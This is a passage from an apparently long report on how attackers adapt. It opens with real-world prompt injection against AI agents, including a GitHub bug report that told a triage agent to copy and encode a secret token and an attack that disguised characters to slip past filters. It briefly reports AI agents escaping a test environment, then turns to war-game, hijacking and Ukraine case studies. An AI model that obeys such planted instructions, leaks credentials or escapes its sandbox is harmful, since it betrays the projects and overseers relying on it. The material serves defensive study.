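On web pages, most injections show little sign of adaptation. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates account for 95% of the injections in their full collection, which includes some from two other sources. The most common template is a command to the AI to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. More than half of the injections are meant to disrupt the AI's work, and only 13 out of 15,387 are meant to steal data. About two thirds of the pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection then.

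Some site owners put text addressed to AI systems in headers, the technical information that a web server sends with a page and browsers don't display. IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes a scan by the company Signals Corps of 217 million server responses, which found nearly 8,000 sites sending such headers. Only some of these sites tried to manipulate the AI, and one told it to answer "meow".

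The 43 attacks on GitHub are rarer but much more targeted. Many projects there use agents to sort bug reports, which anyone can write. An attacker can hide instructions in a comment that GitHub doesn't display but the agent still receives. Nakibly and Babo found that 24 of the attacks addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read how the agent worked.

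One of the nine, from July 2026, was hidden in an apparently ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. It instructed the agent that checks for duplicate reports to use its command tool to copy a secret access token to a place where a later step might publish it. The command also encoded the token, which would stop GitHub from recognising and masking it. In another project, an attacker posted the same request twice, disguising the characters the second time to get past filters.

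The number of attacks on GitHub shows no clear trend. Nakibly and Babo found 15 in June 2026, 5 in July, 8 in August and 4 in September, but one account posted 11 of June's attacks on a single day. Without those 11, the monthly counts are 4, 5, 8 and 4, while the number of new posts grew by 55%.

Security companies report more serious activity but give less detail. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes a file that the company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. It contained instructions for AI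 agents to install malware and steal login tokens. The company says it stopped the attack before any serious damage but couldn't determine how the file got there.

Figures from such companies can also be easy to misread. Ox Security flagged some MCP servers (programs that supply agents with tools) as suspicious and found prompt injection or a related attack in 22% of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports this figure but omits the share of all MCP servers that Ox flagged, so users can't judge from it how risky a typical server is.

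### How often the planted text works

None of these counts measures how often real agents obeyed. To estimate this, Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats. The models followed the injection instead of the request in 3.9% of runs when the page was plain text and 1.1% when it was in HTML, the code behind a web page. The lower rate for HTML is only partly a sign of resistance. HTML shows a model which text is hidden, but it is also much longer, and a fifth of the HTML runs ended in errors.

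Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks on five models with imitation tools. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, carried out all or part of eight attacks, and the other four carried out none. Small, fast models are a natural choice for an agent that has to read every new bug report. The researchers judged only each model's first response, so they might have missed attacks that take several steps.

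These rates are far below the 90% or more that adaptive attacks often reached in tests of injection defences, but in the replays nobody rewrote an injection after it failed.

When Nakibly and Babo removed the hidden comments, no model carried out any of the attacks. But two thirds of the hidden texts they found on GitHub were projects' own notes to their AI agents, which this remedy would also delete. In ten projects, they found 47 notes that record an approval or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could type the same words and fool an agent that doesn't check who wrote them. The researchers found no attacker copying a project's real notes, but they didn't check whether the agents verify the author.

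### What the counts miss

Researchers can count only the attacks they detect, and an adaptive attacker tries to avoid detection. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 known phrases, so they could have missed injections that used other words or another language, and they would have missed sites that show their injections only to AI agents. In the resumes, over 90% of the injections contained no explicit instruction, so a search for phrases like "ignore previous instructions" would probably have missed most of them.

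Nakibly and Babo looked for hidden text instead of particular phrases, which avoids that problem but leaves out injections in plain sight. They used AI models to narrow the search and then checked the remaining candidates by hand. The manual check removed false alarms but couldn't recover attacks the models had missed.

A trend in detected attacks can therefore be misleading. If researchers detect half of 100 attacks one year and a fifth of 200 the next, their count falls from 50 to 40 even though the number of attacks has doubled. A better detector could make the count rise while attacks fall.

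These observations also lack a comparison group. If a project filters its bug reports and no one steals its tokens, the filter may have worked, or no competent attacker may have tried. To find out which, researchers would need to compare it with similar projects without the filter, preferably chosen at random. The spam archive has the same limitation, since it records which tricks spammers stopped using but not what they would have done if the filters hadn't changed.

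Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because attackers are automating their work with AI agents. In a July 2026 incident, the adaptive adversary was a group of AI agents under test. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that they escaped OpenAI's testing environment and got into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

### Why a complete fix is doubtful

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explained why it doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, draws the same contrast with databases as Narisetty and colleagues and traces it to how a language model works. The model only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text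 as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it, but the model doesn't inherently distinguish data from instructions. David C concludes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection.

This is a strong argument against expecting a guarantee from the model itself, but it doesn't set a minimum for how often attacks succeed. Four of the five models in the GitHub replays never obeyed the injected instructions, although they have no more built-in distinction between instructions and data than the fifth. A low failure rate may be good enough for an agent that summarises articles, but it is less reassuring for one that holds passwords, because an attacker can keep trying. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise says that this problem can't be solved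 once and then left alone.

David C therefore recommends outside limits on the agent's actions, such as those in CaMeL. One rule he cites is that an agent reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, the agent that checked Gemini CLI's bug reports for duplicates would have had no access token to steal, because a stranger who files a bug report doesn't have one. He also advises logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine an attack, and the early failures may expose the attacker.

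## Case reports from war games, hijackings and war

Logging an attacker's failed attempts helps only if someone recognises what they mean. In war games and in war, commanders have often seen signs of an attack and mistaken them for routine activity. Their opponents could also make moves the commanders hadn't planned for.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

In July and August 2002, more than 13,500 members of the US armed forces took part in Millennium Challenge, a war game set in 2007 that combined computer simulation with live landings and parachute drops. The fullest account, *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), draws on interviews with most of the senior officers involved. The US side, Blue, had 350 people under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Its enemy, Red, had 90 people under Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, who played a rogue commander in control of over half of a country in the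 Middle East.

Blue was trying out a new intelligence process, operational net assessment, meant to predict how the enemy would react to each US action. In a press conference that September, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, described the process as a tool "supposed to allow us to see all, know all". Blue's planning assumed at least that Blue would choose when the fighting began and that its intelligence would detect any attack in preparation.

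Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, explains that he knew US (Blue) forces could intercept radio and telephone traffic, so he sent sensitive orders by courier and had his control towers signal to aircraft with lights. On 26 July he rehearsed his attack with about two thirds of the aircraft he planned to use, keeping them over land, and Blue didn't react. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *War Game Raises Questions* (2002), his Red force also repeated a pattern of naval movements until Blue accepted it as normal as its warships approached. The signal to attack was a code word in the call to prayer on government radio.

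Blue had issued an ultimatum that expired on 27 July. Early that morning, Van Riper saw a second group of amphibious ships moving through the straits. Two attempts to open talks had failed, and he decided to strike first. Missiles from land, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft overwhelmed the fleet's defences, while speedboats loaded with explosives made suicide attacks. He told Zenko that the attack took five or perhaps ten minutes.

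Blue's staff had some warning. Van Riper quotes an intelligence summary dated 15 July, which noted that Red's flights over water looked like training for a near-simultaneous strike on an important US ship. Cash said the organisers could see the attack coming and Bell suspected it, but Bell's staff had no idea. The possibility was in the staff's papers, however, so they were not strictly unaware of it.

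Accounts differ on how many ships Red sank. Zenko gives 19, including the aircraft carrier and five amphibious ships, as does Jones in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*. OODA Loop, citing the newsletter *Inside the Pentagon*, gives 16, which it describes as an entire fleet. The umpires ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. But Van Riper explains that they based their ruling on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue, so four isn't an estimate of the damage.

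The simulation also had faults that favoured Red. Blue's defensive missiles couldn't shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, so a retired naval officer who had assessed the damage repeated his assessment without hits from such missiles. Excluding those hits saved only one ship, a cruiser.

Two other faults may have mattered more. General William Kernan, whose command ran the game, said that the live ships had to keep to fixed training lanes close to shore. The computer put the simulated fleet in the same place, within sight of the enemy, although the Navy would normally have stayed over the horizon. The organisers had also switched off some of the ships' self-defence systems because they kept firing at civilian traffic in the simulation. Only a rerun with both faults corrected could show how many ships Red would have sunk by surprise alone.

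### What the umpires kept out

Kernan had most of the fleet refloated. The live part of the game included a parachute drop and a Marine landing, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. General Peter Pace defends the decision in The Irish Times' *When 'Saddam' won the war*, saying that a force killed on the first day would have sat idle for the next 13 days. Jones reports a different reason, that an umpire decided the attack wouldn't have happened in a real war.

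The two reasons have different consequences. Players who restart a game because they need the pieces can still learn from the defeat, whereas a ruling that the attack was impossible gives them nothing to learn. Van Riper had expected a restart, according to OODA Loop. His main complaint was about the limits that followed:

| What Red wanted to do | Ruling | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Have terrorists shoot down an aircraft bringing in US forces | Not approved | The computer handling the deployment had too little memory to change its run |
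| Use nerve gas against an invasion | Refused | It didn't fit the commander's character, and Blue's response would have required a higher level of secrecy |
| Protect its anti-aircraft weapons | Some had to turn on their radars so that Blue could strike them | The live parachute drop had to go ahead |
| Defend four islands | The forces on two had to surrender | Blue couldn't gather enough force to take all four |
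| Hide its commander | The umpires scripted his location each day from 5 August | Blue couldn't find him |

Kernan gave another reason for the ban on nerve gas. In a real war, US forces would have waited for the gas to clear or landed elsewhere, but the exercise had neither the time nor another training area.

Some of these limits were necessary because the game used real troops and aircraft. The limits in the last two rows are harder to defend, because they removed problems that the enemy had created for Blue's plan. In either case, Blue's eventual victory doesn't show how its plan would have fared against the excluded moves. The summary of U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes the game as the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. Yet Zenko quotes the same report as stating that the organisers constrained Red until "the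 end state was scripted".

An umpire thus turns an open conflict back into a formal game, and his list of allowed moves can be wrong. He may forbid something a real enemy would do, such as using gas, or permit something a real fleet would have prevented by staying farther from shore. He can also give one side powers it doesn't have. In a game the year before, the umpires told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were.

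The game is weak evidence of how quickly Blue could adapt. Bell's staff applied what they had learned and repelled later attacks, but with a restored fleet. Van Riper also gave up command six days into the game, after the umpires began sending orders directly to his chief of staff. Bell adapted more slowly and more lastingly in his later commands, where by his own estimate he set up at least 20 red teams, groups whose job is to attack their own side's plans.

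### A detector that had only seen people walk

A much smaller military test had almost no rules. In its Squad X program, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing a system to detect people approaching a squad. Paul Scharre describes the test in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, the organisers challenged them to touch the robot carrying it without being detected.

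All eight Marines succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system's fixed assumption was that an approaching person would look like the people in its training data, who had been walking. Knowing how DARPA had trained the system was enough for the Marines to guess what it would miss, without a copy of the program or any practice against it. They took less than a day, and the system could not adjust during the test.

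Phil Root of DARPA recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time", so a human sentry would probably have noticed the Marines. But the account doesn't include how often the system detected Marines who walked up to it undisguised that day. If it missed many of those too, the disguises explain less of the Marines' success. Scharre also cautioned that the test didn't represent what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since then. DARPA could have added boxes and somersaults to the training data, though the Go programs that trained on known attacks kept losing to new variants of them.

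### Hijackers who didn't want to bargain

The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 11, 2001 attacks for the US government, identified a similar assumption in the training of airline crews, that hijackers wanted to live and wanted something they could bargain for, such as asylum or the release of prisoners. Under a policy called the Common Strategy, crews learned to accommodate hijackers' demands, land the plane and leave the rest to the authorities. In earlier hijackings, the longer the crisis lasted, the more likely it was to end peacefully.

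The policy was no secret, so the plotters needed to find out only the practical details. In the summer of 2001, some of them took flights across the United States to observe the crews. According to the Commission, they carried box cutters without difficulty and concluded that the best time to attack was 10 to 15 minutes after take-off, when the cockpit door usually opened for the first time. (This part of the account comes largely from interrogations of captured plotters, whom the Commission couldn't question itself.)

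During the attacks, the hijackers encouraged everyone on board to keep believing that this was the old kind of hijacking. On the first plane, one of them told the passengers they would be okay if they stayed quiet and that the plane was returning to the airport. On the fourth, United 93, the hijacker flying the plane mentioned a bomb and "our demands".

United 93 took off more than 25 minutes late, so its passengers had time to learn what had happened to the other planes. The Commission's timeline shows how quickly they changed their minds:

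| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 | The first plane hits the World Trade Center |
| 9:03 | The second plane hits |
| 9:24 | United 93's pilots receive a warning to beware of cockpit intrusions |
| 9:26 | The captain asks the airline to confirm the message |
| 9:28 | Hijackers storm the cockpit |
| 9:57 | Passengers begin their assault |
| 10:03 | The plane crashes in a field in Pennsylvania |

The passengers called friends and family, heard about the World Trade Center and, according to one caller, voted on whether to fight. They attacked 29 minutes after the hijackers had taken over, when the plane was about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington. News from the ground clearly helped, but it may not have been essential, because a passenger on the second plane had told his mother, minutes before it crashed, that people were thinking of storming the cockpit.

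The Common Strategy may have been right for the hijackings that crews had known. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1% of the people on board die if the crew cooperates with a bargaining hijacker and 10% die if it resists. With a suicidal hijacker, everyone on board dies if the crew cooperates and half die if it resists. Cooperating then saves more lives overall as long as fewer than about 15% of hijackers are suicidal. Counting deaths on the ground would lower that threshold, but a policy based on past cases could still have been sensible until an adversary exploited it.

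Suicide hijacking was also a known possibility. In 1994, hijackers had seized an Air France plane that they apparently meant to blow up or crash in Paris. Early in 2001, the Federal Aviation Administration mentioned suicide hijackings in a presentation to airlines and airports, but said it had no indication that any group was thinking of one. As with the warning to Blue's staff, the officials had considered the move and dismissed it.

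After September 2001, airlines fitted reinforced cockpit doors that pilots could lock from inside, on the assumption that the danger would come from the cabin. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot locked his captain out and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. The assumption had lasted more than a decade before the crash exposed it, much longer than the half hour in which the passengers on United 93 had revised theirs.

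### Clausewitz, Luttwak and Boyd

Military theorists have long treated this kind of adaptation as normal. Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, compared war to a pair of wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. He contrasted war with crafts that work on lifeless material. An enemy reacts, so a commander can't calculate the effect of an action as though the other side would stay still.

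Edward Luttwak argues in *Strategy* (1987) that an army may do better to advance by a bad road than a good one if the enemy leaves the bad road undefended because it is bad, as the French did with the Ardennes in 1940. An enemy who anticipates this may guard the bad road, so the commander has to guess, as in matching pennies. Luttwak applies similar reasoning to weapons. The more successful a new device is, the more effort the enemy puts into countering it, so a modest device that attracts less attention can stay useful for longer.

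John Boyd, an American fighter pilot, emphasized speed. He described each side in a conflict as repeatedly observing, orienting itself, deciding and acting, a cycle known as the OODA loop. If one side completes its cycle faster, the other keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd cited the Korean War, in which American F-86 pilots could see more and change manoeuvres more quickly than pilots of Soviet-built MiG-15s. The American pilots were also better trained on average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of speed.

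Boyd considered orientation most important, meaning the mental picture a person uses to interpret what they see. In Millennium Challenge, Blue's officers could exchange messages almost instantly, but this didn't help them because they misread Red's preparations. Faster communication can also spread a wrong picture more quickly.

### Measure and countermeasure in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced unusually specific estimates of how long a new weapon stays effective. Ukraine received American Excalibur artillery shells, which use satellite signals to find their targets. In March 2024, Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that 70% of the shells had hit their targets at first, but only 6% did six weeks later, after Russia had adapted its jamming. The *Washington Post*, citing confidential Ukrainian assessments, reported a similar fall, to below 10%,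 but said that it took months.

Pilots of first-person-view drones, who steer by watching video from the drone's camera, rely on a similar assumption, that their radio link will keep working. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's first-person-view drones failed to reach their targets. Even so, they credited small drones with 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. A cheap weapon may therefore remain very useful even when a countermeasure stops most attempts.

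In the war in Ukraine, both sides changed radio frequencies to avoid jamming and then adapted their jammers in response. In June 2025, when the British government announced a deal to share drone technology with Ukraine, it said the technology was evolving every six weeks on average. The government didn't explain how it had calculated this, and a short cycle helped to justify the deal.

Changes to hardware have taken longer. In 2024, Russian units began using drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed like a radio link. From that August, they used these drones widely in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine was testing its own versions by the end of the year and used them in growing numbers in 2025. In the meantime, soldiers relied on cruder defences such as nets over roads.

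According to Ukrainian air force data reported by the *Financial Times*, the share of Russia's long-range attack drones that got through rose from about 5% in the first three months of 2025 to about 15% in the next three, as Russia sent more of them and flew them above the range of machine guns. The same data put Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles at 37% in August and 6% in September. Officials attributed this fall to Russian changes that let the missiles swerve in the last moments of flight, after the defending system had predicted their path. But a shortage of interceptor missiles or a change of targets could also lower the rate, and two months are too few to establish a trend.

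One of the fastest reported countermeasures came from SpaceX, the company that runs the Starlink satellite internet service. Ukraine had complained since early 2024 that Russian troops were using Starlink. In late January 2026, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said his ministry had asked SpaceX to stop Russian drones from using it. On 1 February, SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, said the company's measures appeared to have worked, and Ukraine then began restricting the service to registered terminals. Russia had relied on a service that a third party could withdraw within days, a move that a model of the war with only two players would have left out.

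These intervals don't give a single speed of adaptation. Changing a frequency or a setting can take weeks, and producing a new kind of drone can take most of a year. People also quote the shortest intervals most often. If an army introduces 100 devices, and its enemy counters ten within two months and the rest after a year or more, a reporter who describes only those ten will make two months look typical.

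### Judging a case report

Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Whether the staff should have acted on the air rehearsal before Van Riper's attack depends on how often Red had flown in such numbers without attacking, even though the rehearsal now seems an obvious sign. If Red had done so on ten earlier days, ignoring the eleventh would have been a reasonable mistake, and a patient adversary could deliberately cause it. The Commission acknowledged that the signs of the September 2001 attacks were also much easier to pick out afterwards.

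The best-known cases are also a biased sample. Writers retell the story of the Marines in a cardboard box because it is funny, and the story of Millennium Challenge because the weaker side won. No comparable list exists of tests in which the detector caught intruders in odd disguises, or of attackers who gave up after finding that an assumption was true.

Most of the people giving these accounts had a stake in how the events were judged. Zenko warns that many accounts of Millennium Challenge rely on Van Riper, who distrusted the concepts under test before the game began. Anderson and Dilegge (2015) are even harsher about the organisers in *Six Rules for Wargaming*, claiming that the organisers got rid of independent analysts who had advised scrapping the concepts, but Anderson served on Van Riper's team. Kernan denied that the organisers had preconceived anything. In Ukraine, both armies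 have reasons to exaggerate their successes and conceal what still works.

Kernan and Van Riper are both more believable because each conceded something that hurt his own case. Kernan admitted that Red sank the fleet, and Van Riper reported that a fault in the simulation had helped him. Van Riper's report reproduces dated messages from the umpires, including a 29 July order for Red's air defences to switch on their radars and absorb Blue's strikes. These messages are better evidence of scripting than either general's recollections, because the umpires wrote them to run the game rather than to win an argument about it afterwards.
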